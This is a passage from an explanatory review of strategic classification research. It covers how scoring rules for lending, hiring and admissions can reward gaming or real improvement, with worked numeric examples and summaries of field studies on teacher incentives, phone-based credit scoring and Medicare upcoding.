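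A university that only wants its students to do better can skip the last step, because it has to learn what its weights cause but not what each feature causes. In the table, both weights raise college grades by the same amount. The SAT has no effect of its own, but giving it weight still raises college grades because some of the effort people put into raising their SAT scores is real study. If the university limits the sum of the squared weights, the most effective rule therefore gives the SAT and school grades equal weight.

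The distinction matters when a rule affects outcomes by a hidden route. The car insurer's customers drive more defensively once they own a new car, which breaks the second condition, and Harris and colleagues note that a rule isn't a valid instrument in that model. The method would estimate that car ownership and the motorcycle licence have effects of 2 and −1 on safety, when the true effects are 0 and 1. But 2 and −1 are also the weights that improve safety most, so an insurer using these estimates would choose the right rule for encouraging safer driving despite being wrong about what makes people safe.

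When features affect one another, the designer may want to learn the whole causal graph. *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* gives a method for working out the direction of each link by rewarding one feature at a time and observing how applicants respond. For one family of cost functions, this takes as many rounds as there are features. For a broader family, it takes up to n(n − 1)/2 rounds for n features, or 45 for ten, and works only for certain graphs. The method allows for nonlinear relationships, but it assumes that the designer already knows which features are directly linked, that applicants know the full graph, and that no hidden cause affects more than one feature.

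### When the designer sees only the people it accepts

A university learns the college grades of the students it admits, but usually not how the others would have done. *Causal Strategic Learning with Competitive Selection* (Vo, Aadil and colleagues, 2023) shows that the instrument method fails when outcomes are missing in this way. Suppose the university puts more weight on the SAT and therefore admits more students from rich families, who would have got higher college grades anyway. The average college grade goes up, although no student has learned any more.

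They solve this by comparing pairs of rules whose weights are in the same proportion, such as 0.3 and 0.3 followed by 0.6 and 0.6, and admitting people by rank. If everyone responds to the larger weights by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, so the university admits the same kinds of people both times. Any difference between the two groups is then due to extra effort. With the numbers from the table, SAT scores would rise by 1.8, school grades by 0.6 and college grades by 0.3. A second pair of rules, with weights in a different proportion, gives another equation, and solving the two together gives the effects of both features.

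The requirement that everyone respond by the same amount is demanding. If richer applicants can afford more test drill, larger weights will change the ranking as well as the scores. Competition between universities also complicates matters, because each university's rule affects how the same applicants spend their time and where they enrol. Vo and colleagues show that the universities can all recover the true effects if they all scale their weights up and down at the same time, and suggest that a regulator could organise this.

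### Trial rules and slow results

While the designer learns, applicants are judged by rules the designer knows may be wrong. Bechavod and colleagues consider the simplest experiment, rewarding one feature at a time, but reject it partly because a bank may not want to lend "blindly" while ignoring most of what it knows about a borrower. Updating the rule regularly looks more like ordinary business, but their way of breaking ties still puts a large weight on a feature because nobody knows what it does. Some people will therefore get loans, and others will be turned down, for reasons that later prove irrelevant.

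Random weights raise a similar problem. Two equally good applicants may get different scores because one applied in a week when the SAT counted for more. Harris and colleagues accept that people may see this as unfair, and suggest keeping the random changes small enough to be acceptable for the decision in question. Smaller changes slow the learning. The upper bound they prove on the error is proportional to 1/(σ²√T), where σ measures the spread of the weights and T is the number of applicants. By that formula, halving the spread means the university needs 16 times as many applicants for the same accuracy.

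Some applicants also lose more than others. Harris and colleagues show that when a rule rewards non-causal features, two people with the same causal features and the same ability to improve them can get very different scores because one finds the non-causal features easier to change. The gap has no upper limit. In the university example, a student who can't afford test drill does worst under the trial rules that favour the SAT, even though drill doesn't improve anyone's college grades.

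Testing can also take a long time, because borrowers can take years to default and students take years to graduate. Suppose each batch of applicants needs one year to respond to a rule and three more to show results. A method that tests ten features one at a time, and needs each batch's results before choosing the next rule, would take 40 years, and the causes may have changed by then. Random weights are much quicker, because the university can try many versions on the same year's applicants and wait only once. It could also use past changes to its rule, provided the reasons for them had nothing to do with who was applying. But applicants can respond only to weights they know about, and school grades take years to build, so the university would have to announce different weights to different pupils long before they applied.

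Testing the activity may often be easier than testing the rule. The software company could keep its usual rule and use a lottery for course places, like the one described earlier, to find out within months whether the course builds skill. The lottery wouldn't show how many applicants would take the course if the rule rewarded it, or how many would find an easier way to get the points.

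## Does a rule built for accuracy also encourage improvement?

A designer who knows what causes what still has to decide what the rule is for. Shavit and colleagues separate three goals: predicting accurately how people will do after they respond to the rule, getting them to do as well as possible, and finding out how much each feature affects the outcome. A teacher setting a test, for example, may care more about getting students to learn than about ranking them correctly.

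One rule can sometimes achieve all three goals. Car insurers often charge people less if they have taken a driving course. The discount persuades more people to take the course, and if it makes them safer drivers, they have fewer accidents and the insurer's predictions stay accurate. But Shavit and colleagues note that the goals can conflict, in which case no single rule achieves them all.

### Three goals and three sets of weights

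An invented example, based on their linear model, shows how the conflict arises. The software company predicts job performance from a theory test and a practical test. Each extra point on either test improves performance by 1. Past applicants who scored a point higher in theory also tended to have had better teachers, which improved their performance by another 2. The company can't see how good an applicant's teachers were. The two scores were equally spread out and unrelated to each other.

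An hour of preparation adds 1 point in theory or 2 points in the practical, and *t* hours on either cost an applicant ½t². If the tests have weights w₁ and w₂, each applicant adds w₁ points in theory and 4w₂ in the practical, so performance rises by w₁ + 4w₂. The best weights depend on the goal:

| Goal | Weight on theory | Weight on practical |
|---|---|---|
| Find the true effects | 1 | 1 |
| Predict performance | 3 | 1 |
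| Raise performance | 1 part | 4 parts |

With weights of 3 and 1, predictions rise by 13 and performance by only 7, but the company can correct the predictions by subtracting 6 from each. Shavit and colleagues limit the sum of the squared weights, because otherwise larger weights would always raise performance further. If the limit is 10, the sum for the most accurate rule, weights in a ratio of 1 to 4 raise performance by about 13. But these weights predict badly because they give little weight to the theory test, the company's only clue to who had good teachers.

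If the company could also measure the quality of teaching, the most accurate weights on the two tests would be 1 and 1, the same as the true effects. But the best weights for raising performance would still be 1 to 4, because practical skill takes less effort to build.

### What accuracy costs qualified people

When people can't change the target at all, a more accurate rule can be worse for those who already qualify. Researchers call the cost that qualified people must bear to be accepted the *social burden*. Take the 1,000 applicants again, who will fake up to 10 points at a cost of 0.1 each and are skilled if they start at 70 or above. Raising the pass mark changes who pays for the faking:

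| Pass mark | Unskilled applicants who pass | Total cost to unskilled applicants | Total cost to skilled applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| 75 | 50 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Applicants spend a total of 50 on faking in every case, but at a mark of 80 the skilled applicants spend all of it. The first 5 points of the increase remove half of the mistakes and add 12.5 to what skilled applicants spend, while the next 5 remove the other half and add 37.5. A company that cared about its applicants might therefore raise the mark only part of the way.

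According to *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, Milli and colleagues (2019) found in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* that a designer who anticipates gaming makes the people being judged worse off if their features have no effect on the target.

### A pass mark for people who can improve

The best pass mark depends on whether people become more qualified as they raise their scores. In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, Shrivastava and colleagues compare the best pass marks on a single score in three cases: nobody responds to the rule, every response is fake, or people who reach a new score become as likely to succeed as those who already had it (which may not happen in practice). They prove that the best mark when people improve is never lower than when nobody responds, and never higher than when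 people fake.

Suppose 400 applicants have scores spread evenly between 50 and 90, and each is willing to raise their score by up to 10 points. The share who can do the job rises steadily from 10% at a starting score of 50 to 50% at 70, then quickly to 80% at 75, and slowly to 95% at 90. If nobody responded to the rule, a pass mark of 70 would lead to the fewest mistakes, counting both people accepted who can't do the job and people rejected who can, because half of the applicants at that score can do the job.

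| Pass mark | Expected mistakes if responses are fake | Expected mistakes if people improve | Extra people able to do the job if they improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 116 | 106 | 10 |
| 75 | 101 | 76 | 25 |
| 80 | 96 | 85 | 11 |

If people improve, 75 is the best of these marks, because applicants who aim for it go through the range where ability rises fastest. With a mark of 80, those who respond improve only slightly more, and the higher mark discourages people who start between 65 and 70, who would have gained the most.

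In this example, the most accurate pass mark also produces the most improvement, but that isn't always so. If the share of people who could do the job rose from 10% at a score of 50 to 40% at 55, and hardly rose after that, a pass mark of 55 would produce a lot of improvement, but most of the people who reached it still couldn't do the job.

A designer may not know how the success rate will change. Shrivastava and colleagues prove that, even if everyone improves, the best rule against faking never makes more mistakes than the best rule for people who don't respond. In the table, the rule against faking makes 85 mistakes, compared with 106 for the other rule. They call it the safe choice, which is true if only the number of mistakes matters.

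The theorem is about the best possible rules, and a classifier trained on real data can fall well short of them. In their census simulation, a classifier that took improvement into account misclassified 6.4% of people after they responded, and 2,310 people improved. An ordinary classifier misclassified 40.6%, and 1,330 improved. One designed to resist faking misclassified 19.5%, but only 725 improved. The accuracy ranking varied by dataset. On law-school data, the classifier designed to resist faking misclassified 30% of people and the ordinary one 5%.

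### When should a rule use only causes?

Góis and colleagues, in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, show that a rule using only causal features can be perfectly accurate once people respond. In one of their examples, with the numbers rescaled here, a bank sees applicants' income and education but not their family's wealth. Half the applicants come from wealthy families and need an income of at least 25 to repay a loan. The others need at least 50. Education again predicts repayment without causing it, because people from wealthy families tend to have more of it. Incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A loan is worth 10 to an applicant and each added point of income costs 0.4, so applicants will add at most 25 points to get one.

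The bank ignores education and lends to everyone with an income of at least 50. Applicants with incomes between 25 and 50 raise them to 50, where anyone can repay. Those below 25 don't try, and none of them could have repaid. The bank lends to 75% of applicants and makes no mistakes. If people later became willing to add more points, it would still make no mistakes.

The linear rule that best fits the old data also gives credit for education, and it accepts people on lower incomes. After applicants respond to it, the bank lends to 87% of them, including 16% who can't repay. Nobody games this rule by getting more education, because a unit of income adds more than four times as much to the score as a unit of education. But many people stop raising their incomes before they can repay. The share of applicants who can repay rises from 62.5% to 71% under this rule, and to 75% under the rule that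 uses only income. In this example, the income-only rule is more accurate and also produces more improvement.

The general theorem has several conditions:

- The target depends only on the causal features and a hidden factor, with no further element of chance.
- Raising a causal feature never makes the target worse.
- The hidden factor matters only within a limited range, which is from 25 to 50 in the example.
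- Everyone in that range is willing to make the effort to get out of it.

If some people might fail to repay whatever their income, for instance, no pass mark could guarantee repayment. The last condition is sufficient but not always necessary. In the example, the most accurate linear rule uses only income as long as people will add at least about 17 points. If they will add less, it uses education as well.

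### Are the applicants better off?

Góis and colleagues also show that borrowers prefer the rule fitted to the old data if the loan is the only benefit counted. Their average gain, after subtracting the cost of raising their incomes, is about 7.6 under that rule and 6.25 under the rule that uses only income. Góis and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, people always lose in the short term when an institution switches to the most accurate rule that anticipates their responses.

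But a borrower who defaults may lose a home. The rule that uses only income spares 16% of applicants from a loan they can't repay. In exchange, 12% fewer applicants get loans, and people spend about 0.15 more on average to raise their incomes. The switch therefore pays off for borrowers on average if a default costs more than

(0.15 + 0.1225 × 10) / 0.16 ≈ 8.5.

This is less than the loan's value of 10. The switch can help borrowers even if those who default are still slightly better off than people who never got a loan, because some who would have defaulted now raise their incomes further and keep the full benefit.

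The average doesn't show that some applicants lose out. For example, suppose an applicant from a wealthy family has an income of 20 and an education typical of that group. Under the rule fitted to the old data, she can get a loan by raising her income to about 32, and she will repay it. Under the other rule she would have to reach 50, which costs more than the loan is worth, so she gives up. Under the theorem, this counts as a correct rejection because she can't repay on an income of 20.

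### What the designer gives up by ignoring a predictor

If chance also affects repayment, a rule that uses only causes will make some mistakes. Góis and colleagues measure these mistakes by log loss, which penalises a wrong prediction more heavily the more confident it is. They prove that ignoring the non-causal features adds a limited amount to this loss, at most 1 bit if the hidden factor has two values, but using those features can add an unlimited amount once people change them.

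In an extreme case, half of all applicants repay and income doesn't help to predict who will. In the old data, 99% of graduates repaid, compared with 1% of everyone else. A bank that uses degrees to predict repayment has an average loss of 0.08 bits, while one that ignores them has a loss of 1 bit. If everyone then gets a degree and it makes no difference to repayment, the loss for the bank that uses degrees rises to 3.3 bits. If 99.9% of graduates had repaid in the old data, that bank's loss would rise to about 5 bits.

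The unlimited penalty comes from using log loss. If the banks count mistakes instead, both are wrong about half of their applicants after people respond, but the one that used degrees did much better before then. A bank that only approves or refuses loans therefore has less reason to drop a good predictor than the theorem suggests, and less than a bank that sets interest rates by the exact probability of default.

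How easily people can change non-causal features also matters. In simulations by Góis and colleagues, rules that used every feature did far worse than rules that used only causes when the non-causal features were easy to change, and slightly better when they were hard to change. One test used real data on income and age, and treated age as the non-causal feature that people could change, though real borrowers can't change their age.

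*Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) had already compared these two kinds of rule. According to Góis and colleagues, it shows that when a rule is based only on causes, people's responses change how many people have each set of features. With other rules, people also game the features, so the relationship between features and outcomes changes too.

### Why caution helps when people really improve

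Attias, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Learning with Improvements*, study a designer who must learn the right rule from past data. In their hiring example, everyone who reaches a certain test score will succeed in the job, but the employer doesn't know what that score is. Suppose the score is 70 and applicants can raise theirs by up to 10 points through real learning. Any pass mark from 70 to 80 then produces no mistakes, because everyone who reaches the mark is qualified by then, and everyone who started at 70 or above can reach it.

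A cautious employer can set the mark at the lowest score of any past applicant who succeeded, which can't be below 70. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, each past applicant had a 10% chance of scoring between 70 and 80. With 44 past applicants, the chance that none did is 0.9⁴⁴, or just under 1%, so the employer has a 99% chance of finding a rule that makes no mistakes. If nobody could improve, the same method would set the mark about 2 points too high on average and reject the qualified people in that gap, which more data would shrink but not reliably close.

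With several features, the cautious rule accepts the smallest group of people that fits the data. For example, if the true rule sets a range for each feature, the employer accepts only people who fall within the range of past successes on every feature. Sharma and Sun (2025), in *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents*, worked out when a designer can learn a rule from a given family whatever changes people can make. The family must not be too complex, and whenever the data include at least one failure, one of the rules that fit the data must accept only people whom all the other fitting rules also accept.

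Caution matters because a rule that wrongly accepts even one value can attract many people to it. In an example from Attias and colleagues, everyone between 0.25 and 0.75 on a scale is qualified except at one exact value, which past data will almost certainly never reveal. People outside this range can move anywhere on the scale, and people inside it can't move. The bad value would hardly matter if nobody could move, but if the designer accepts the whole range, everyone outside it might move to that value. Attias and colleagues assume that people choose the worst option for the designer, so no amount of data guarantees an expected error below 25%. That assumption is pessimistic, but it makes sense if the option that doesn't improve anything is also the easiest.

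Sharma and Sun also consider a designer who accepts only the exact features of people known to have succeeded, so everyone else has to match one of them. If every change is real, this rule never accepts an unqualified person, and it rejects fewer qualified people the further people can move. When people fake, being able to move further usually leads to more mistakes, because they can imitate more of the people who succeeded.

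The method needs a lot of data if there are many features. If people can change each feature by up to 10 points on a 100-point scale, the designer can divide a single feature into 10 intervals and needs a past success in each interval where people can succeed. With five features, the designer needs a past success in up to 100,000 combinations of intervals.

Attias and colleagues ran experiments on three real datasets and one synthetic one. Cautious classifiers often made more mistakes than others at first, but their errors fell quickly, sometimes to zero, as the simulated people improved.

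### What "no mistakes" leaves out

Both papers assume that every change is real. Neither counts it as a mistake when a qualified person has to work to be accepted, or when the pass mark is too high for someone who could have become qualified by reaching a lower one. Suppose the 1,000 applicants earn their extra points by real work, at the same cost, and become skilled on reaching 70. Pass marks of 70, 75 and 80 all result in no mistakes, but they produce 100, 50 and 0 new engineers respectively, and cost the applicants who were already skilled 0, 12.5 and 50.

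When the points are fake, only a mark of 80 results in no mistakes. A company that doesn't know whether applicants will fake or improve must therefore use 80 to guarantee perfect accuracy, even though that mark produces no improvement.

A cautious rule can sometimes still encourage improvement. Attias and colleagues study a version of the model where people can move only to neighbouring points in a network. They show that a designer can learn a rule that makes no mistakes and also lets people improve whenever this would get them accepted. In the hiring example, a company that was sure the changes were real could collect more data and lower its mark towards 70. It would stay perfectly accurate and gain more engineers.

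### Advice for people who are turned down

Lenders sometimes tell rejected applicants what to change. Researchers call this advice *recourse*, and many methods search for the easiest change that would reverse the decision. That change may not make the applicant more likely to repay. Suppose she can gain the points she needs by opening credit cards she won't use, which takes 1 unit of effort, or by paying off debt, which takes 3. A method that searches only for the easiest way to reverse the decision will recommend the cards, so the lender will be advising her to game its own rule.

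Avasarala and colleagues point out that such advice can also stop working, because when people follow it, the rule becomes less accurate and the lender fits a new one. In a small version of their model, half of past applicants had a credit record one point above average and half one point below, and their repayment scores matched. The lender's first rule gives the record a weight of 1. On the lender's advice, every applicant then raises their record by a number of points equal to its weight, without becoming any more likely to repay.

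The lender refits its rule to the new data, and the best weight is now 0.5. (The model has no constant term, so the lender can't just subtract a point from everyone's prediction.) Applicants respond to the smaller weight with less padding, so the next refit gives a weight of 0.8, the one after that gives 0.61, and the weight eventually settles at about 0.68. If applicants responded three times as strongly, the weight would end up alternating between about 0.87 and 0.13. But if each point added to the record also raised repayment by a point, the weight would stay at 1, and the advice would keep working.

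Avasarala and colleagues' algorithm fits a rule repeatedly to find a settled one, which stays the same when it is fitted again after people respond. They prove that the algorithm reaches such a rule if people don't respond too strongly.

They tested the method on simulated loan applications with seven features, and on records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan. On the simulated data, complete refitting failed to settle when responses were strong, while adjusting the weights a little each round made steady progress. On the Taiwanese data, complete refitting settled within a few rounds at every response strength they tried. The proof covers only responses many millions of times weaker than the strongest ones tested.

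On both datasets, the settled rules predicted better than a rule that ignored people's responses, and the advantage grew as the responses became stronger. The settled rules were also close to the best that an extensive random search found. In one test on the simulated data, applicants couldn't change their savings directly, but their savings still changed substantially because they changed other features that affect savings.

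These results are about prediction and don't show that the advice would help a real client repay. For the Taiwanese clients, Avasarala and colleagues replaced the actual record of defaults with probabilities from a fitted model and estimated the causal effects by regression. The experiments also don't directly measure how much gaming remains. In the small example, the settled rule reduces padding from 1 point to 0.68, but every applicant still pads.

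A lender that wants improvement can instead recommend only changes that raise the target. Avasarala and colleagues cite König and colleagues (2023), who use causal knowledge to find such changes. This would rule out opening unused credit cards and leave only the advice to pay off her debt. But opening the cards would still cost the applicant a third as much as paying off the debt, so unless the lender also changes its rule, the advice works only for applicants who don't know about the cards or choose not to open them.

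## How do people respond in practice?

Researchers can't determine from theory whether borrowers who want a better score would open credit cards they won't use or pay off their debts. They have to observe how people respond to an actual rule, and even then a higher score could come from either gaming or improvement.

A good study therefore needs a second, unrewarded measure of the target. Suppose the software company announces that it will hire people based on a coding test, and scores rise. It could also give applicants a different programming task and promise not to use the results in hiring. If applicants who knew about the rule do better on this task than applicants who didn't, they have probably become better programmers, whereas if they do better only on the coding test, they have probably just learned how to score well on it.

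If the second task closely resembles the test, the same tricks will work on both, but if it covers different skills, it may miss something that applicants really learned. Applicants may also not try hard at a task that doesn't count, which makes real differences harder to detect.

### Rewards for teachers and laundry workers

*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) reports a test of this kind from western Kenya. In 1998 and 1999, a Dutch charity offered prizes to teachers in 50 schools, chosen at random from 100 that the education ministry considered most in need of help. The prizes went to the schools with the best or most improved average scores on the district exams. Teachers of the upper grades in a winning school each received a suit, a tea set or something similar, worth 21% to 43% of a month's salary. The charity also gave pupils in all 100 schools its own exams, whose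 results did not affect the prizes.

Scores on the prize formula rose substantially, but teachers could raise them without teaching anything, by getting more pupils to take the exams. A pupil who missed a multiple-choice exam was given a score of 15, while one who guessed would get about 25. If 80 of a school's 100 pupils take the exam and score 40 on average, the school's average is 35. If 10 of the missing pupils then turn up and guess, it rises to 36. Glewwe and colleagues calculate that higher exam participation accounted for two thirds of the actual increase. The charity had penalized missed exams to discourage dropping out, but the dropout rate didn't change.

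Pupils in the prize schools also did better on the district exams, but the differences on the charity's exams were small and statistically insignificant. Gains were larger on multiple-choice questions than on fill-in-the-blank questions, which suggests that pupils had learned techniques such as guessing instead of skipping a question. The gains on the prize formula disappeared after the programme ended.

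Teachers in the comparison schools were absent about 20% of the time, and the prizes did not change teachers' attendance. The prizes did make schools more likely to hold exam preparation sessions, by 4.2 percentage points in the first year and 7.4 in the second, according to J-PAL, a research network that evaluates anti-poverty programmes. In a survey, 75% of teachers in the prize schools said they had assigned more homework because of the programme, but pupils' reports showed no difference in homework between the two groups of schools.

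This is strong evidence that teachers responded narrowly. Pupils may still have learned something, because some of the estimates from the unrewarded exams were slightly positive, and a trial with 100 schools can easily miss a small gain. There was also no sign that exam preparation had drawn effort away from ordinary teaching, which Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts would happen if the two were substitutes. Attendance and homework neither rose nor fell.

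A similar trial in India, published by Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman in 2011, had a different result. In rural Andhra Pradesh, they compared 200 schools where teachers could earn bonuses for better results in mathematics and language with 100 schools where they couldn't. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language. A lead of 0.27 would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. The pupils also did better in science and social studies, which didn't count towards the bonuses.

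The size of the reward probably doesn't explain the difference. The Indian bonuses averaged about 3% of a year's pay, and the Kenyan prizes were worth roughly 2% to 4%. Kenyan teachers may have had an easier way to raise their scores, by getting more pupils to sit the exam. In India, the work that raised mathematics and language scores may also have helped pupils learn other subjects. Neither trial varied these conditions, so the trials can't show which one mattered.

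Brian Jacob's 2005 study of Chicago schools did not use random assignment, but it compared results on two exams. In 1996–97, the city began to hold schools and pupils accountable for their results on one test. Scores on that test rose sharply compared with earlier trends and with other large Midwestern cities, but younger pupils did no better on a low-stakes state exam. Teachers also placed more pupils in special education, held more pupils back a year, and spent less time on science and social studies. An evaluation based only on the high-stakes test would have missed these results and made the policy look like a clear success.

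Outside schools, the target is sometimes easier to measure. In 2016, Timothy Gubler, Ian Larkin and Lamar Pierce published a study of an award for good attendance at one of five industrial laundries. Workers became more punctual, but mainly while they were still eligible for the award, and some called in sick to avoid being marked late. Workers who had already been punctual or highly productive became 6% to 8% less productive, perhaps because they resented an award for something they already did. The researchers estimate that the plant's productivity fell by 1.4% overall, a loss that punctuality records alone would not have shown.

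### What does it cost to change a habit?

These studies show what people did, but not how hard each action was for them. A designer needs to know this to predict how people would respond to a different rule. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) set out to measure it in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*.

Their setting was digital credit in Kenya, where lenders use data about how people use their phones to decide who gets a loan. At the time, 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan. Borrowers know that their behaviour matters. One man used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's decisions for several months, then took $30,000 in a day and vanished. Others save money in their mobile accounts. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, the hope of a larger loan was one of the top five reasons people gave for doing so. Saving may well make someone more likely to repay, so this kind of rule can apparently produce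 both fraud and improvement.

Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that paid people for how they used their phones. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. In some weeks, participants received a fixed payment and had no reason to change their behaviour. In others, the app offered a randomly chosen amount for one behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each evening text. (A shilling was worth about one US cent.) Comparing behaviour in the two kinds of week showed how strongly people responded to the incentives.

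To turn the responses into costs, Björkegren and colleagues assume that changing a behaviour by *a* units in a week costs ½ca², where *c* differs between behaviours. If each unit earns β cents, the best response is

a = β/c.

They estimate *c* at 0.035 for sending texts, so a payment of 1 cent per text should lead to about 29 extra texts a week. These would earn a participant 29 cents and cost about 14 cents' worth of trouble. The same formula gives very different responses for other behaviours:

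| Behaviour | Estimated *c* | Extra units per week at 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Sending or receiving a text in the evening | 0.057 | 18 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Adding a second to the average evening call | 19,761 | almost none |

The order makes sense because people can send texts cheaply whenever they like, but can receive a call only if someone else makes it. The individual figures are less certain. In a direct comparison, each extra cent paid per text produced 24.5 more texts, with a standard error of 16, although the researchers could firmly reject the hypothesis that people responded to none of the payments.

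The experiment also tested the formula's assumption that costs are quadratic. If they are, doubling the payment should double the response, and it roughly did. But people responded less to penalties than to rewards, which the formula doesn't predict.

Participants also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. Someone at the 90th percentile found it about twice as easy as someone at the 10th. People who described their technical skills as advanced found it only 9% easier than others, so most of the variation came from things the researchers hadn't measured.

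The experiment could have shown which behaviours are complements and which are substitutes. Paying people for missed incoming calls, for example, also led them to send more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring them. But only 5.4% of such cross-effects were statistically significant, about what chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold. Björkegren and colleagues therefore set all the cross-effects to zero in their cost estimates. The three cost matrices discussed earlier differed only in these effects, so a designer may struggle to work out which of them applies, even with a fairly large experiment.

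Few designers can run such an experiment, so the researchers also asked 171 people, including academics and online survey workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The correlation between the guessed and measured costs of changing each behaviour was only 0.30. For seven behaviours listed in the online appendix of Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), the guesses implied costs between 3.8 and 5.9, while the measured costs were between 0.035 and 3.5. The people guessing didn't realise how much easier some behaviours were to change than others.

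Even so, the guesses were useful for predicting income. In a simulation, a rule designed with the guessed costs achieved about 80% of the reduction in error that the measured costs made possible. For a rule predicting intelligence, the guesses made practically no difference.

### Showing people the rule

In the last part of the experiment, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings if their phone use looked like that of a particular type of person, such as a high earner. Some participants saw only this offer, while others also saw the formula and a calculator that showed how much different choices would earn.

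People who didn't see the formula tended to guess wrong. High earners in the original data made more calls and sent fewer texts. Participants who had to guess this made slightly fewer calls and sent more texts, though neither change was statistically significant. Across all the rules in the experiment, 38.5% of the estimated changes went in the direction the rule rewarded when people couldn't see the formula, compared with 75.4% when they could.

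The researchers compared two kinds of rule. The standard one fitted the data from weeks without incentives. The other used the estimated costs to allow for manipulation, so it gave less weight to behaviours that people could easily change. In the income rule, for instance, the penalty for each text sent fell from about 0.4 cents to 0.1. The table shows the typical error in dollars, which is the gap between what the rule paid people and what it would have paid if it had known their true characteristics:

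| | Standard rule | Rule that allows for manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Actual error, formula hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Actual error, formula shown | 4.64 | 4.13 |
| Error the model predicted, formula shown | 7.78 | 4.02 |

Publishing the standard rule increased its error by 23%. Publishing the other rule instead would have led to an error only 9% above that of the hidden standard rule. The difference between the two published rules was statistically significant across all outcomes together, but not for income alone. Both rules were poor predictors to begin with, since phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence.

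The bottom row shows that the model correctly predicted that the standard rule would do worse, but greatly overestimated how much worse. One possible reason is that the app never paid more than 1,000 shillings or less than 50, so people near either limit had less to gain from further changes than the model assumed. Others may have tried less hard or found the formula confusing.

Participants were probably better informed than most borrowers because the researchers discussed ways of changing phone behaviour with them when they joined. The researchers did this because people in a real market would learn such tricks over time.

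The experiment didn't test for improvement. Making more calls doesn't raise anyone's income, and the targets were characteristics the researchers had measured separately. In an earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight note that their model leaves out behaviour that affects the target, such as studying for a test. A lender who applied the model to savings would treat all the extra saving as manipulation and might remove a useful incentive.

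### When people misjudge the weights

People can also respond badly to a formula they have seen. In the college application study by Ebrahimi and colleagues, few participants found the best way to divide their 10 hours when the features had unequal weights. The researchers explain this with a formula from behavioural economics, the Prelec function, which describes how people distort probabilities. With two features, a person who should give the first one a weight of *z* behaves as if it were

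p(z) = exp(−(−ln z)^γ).

If γ is 1, the person sees the weight correctly. Smaller values of γ make a large weight look smaller than it is.

Suppose the true weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The best plan, 8 hours on the important feature and 2 on the other, adds 26 points to the weighted score. If γ is 0.55, the person sees the weights as about 0.65 and 0.35. The fifth hour on the important feature, which adds 2.5 points instead of 5, seems worth 2.5 × 0.65 = 1.6, while the first hour on the other seems worth 5 × 0.35 = 1.8. She therefore spends 6 hours on the important feature and 4 on the other, and gains only 24 points.

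Her shortfall of 2 hours is close to the average in the study. Ebrahimi and colleagues calculate that γ was at most 0.64 for people who made this kind of mistake with two features, and at most 0.55 with four.

Other results fit the formula less well. When the weights were similar, some participants put too much time into the résumé, which started with a lower score than the cover letter. The Prelec function can't explain this because it depends only on the weights. With four unequal features, 18 of the 24 participants spent time on the least important one, though any time spent there was wasted. They may have overestimated its weight or disliked leaving a feature untouched.

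The distinction matters for a designer because a clearer chart might help people who misread the weights, but people who want to work on everything may do so however clear the chart is. The study was a short online survey that paid participants $16 an hour, so they had little reason to calculate carefully. Someone applying to college might take more care or ask for help.

Many people respond to algorithms without knowing their weights. Goergen and colleagues reported in 2025 that people tend to present themselves as more analytical when they expect AI to assess them, because they believe it will score analytical thinking highly. If a university used AI to assess applicants, they would therefore tend to present themselves as more analytical even if the algorithm gave no weight to analytical thinking, and that change alone wouldn't show that anyone had become more analytical.

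### Finding insurers who report too many diagnoses

Sometimes researchers can't run an experiment, and the people who might be gaming the rules have reasons to hide it. In the American Medicare programme, the government uses a published formula that pays private health insurers more for enrollees with certain diagnoses. Some insurers illegally report extra diagnoses to raise their payments, which is known as upcoding. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues, in *Who's Gaming the System?*, cite an estimate that upcoding costs taxpayers over $12 billion a year.

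An insurer that reports many diagnoses may be upcoding, or it may have sicker enrollees. Chang and colleagues describe the choice with a version of the usual cost-benefit model. Insurer *p* has enrollees of whom a share *d\** really have some condition, and it chooses the share *d* to report that maximises

R(d) − λₚ c(d − d\*).

R is the payment, *c* is the basic cost of exaggerating, and λₚ measures how reluctant insurer *p* is to game. The government sees *d* but not *d\**, so it can't work out λₚ. It can only set a lower limit on λₚ, by assuming that every reported diagnosis is false.

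Their example shows why those limits can mislead. Let the payment equal the share reported and the basic cost equal the square of the exaggeration. The insurer then exaggerates by 1/(2λ). The first insurer has a λ of 10 and the second a λ of 30:

| | First insurer | Second insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Enrollees who have the condition | 5% | 12% |
| Enrollees reported to have it | 10% | 13.7% |
| True λ | 10 | 30 |
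| Lower limit on λ | 5 | 3.7 |

The second insurer exaggerates by only a third as much as the first, though the lower limits make it look more willing to game. It reports more because its enrollees are sicker.

Chang and colleagues solve this by comparing what each insurer would have reported about the same people. If the second insurer had enrolled the first one's customers, it would have reported 5% + 1.7% = 6.7% of them, compared with the first insurer's 10%. The government can't observe this directly, but it can estimate it from how the second insurer reports similar people among its own customers. This is a causal question in which the insurer is the treatment. The estimates don't give the value of λ for any insurer, but they rank insurers by their willingness to game, which is enough to decide where to send auditors.

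In tests on invented data, where the researchers knew the true ranking, their method found the worst offenders with fewer audits than methods that looked for unusual records or high payments. On real Medicare claims, the method's ranking correlated with the prevalence of for-profit healthcare providers, which other researchers suspect is a cause of upcoding. The Medicare result is encouraging but fairly indirect evidence, because nobody knew which insurers had really upcoded.

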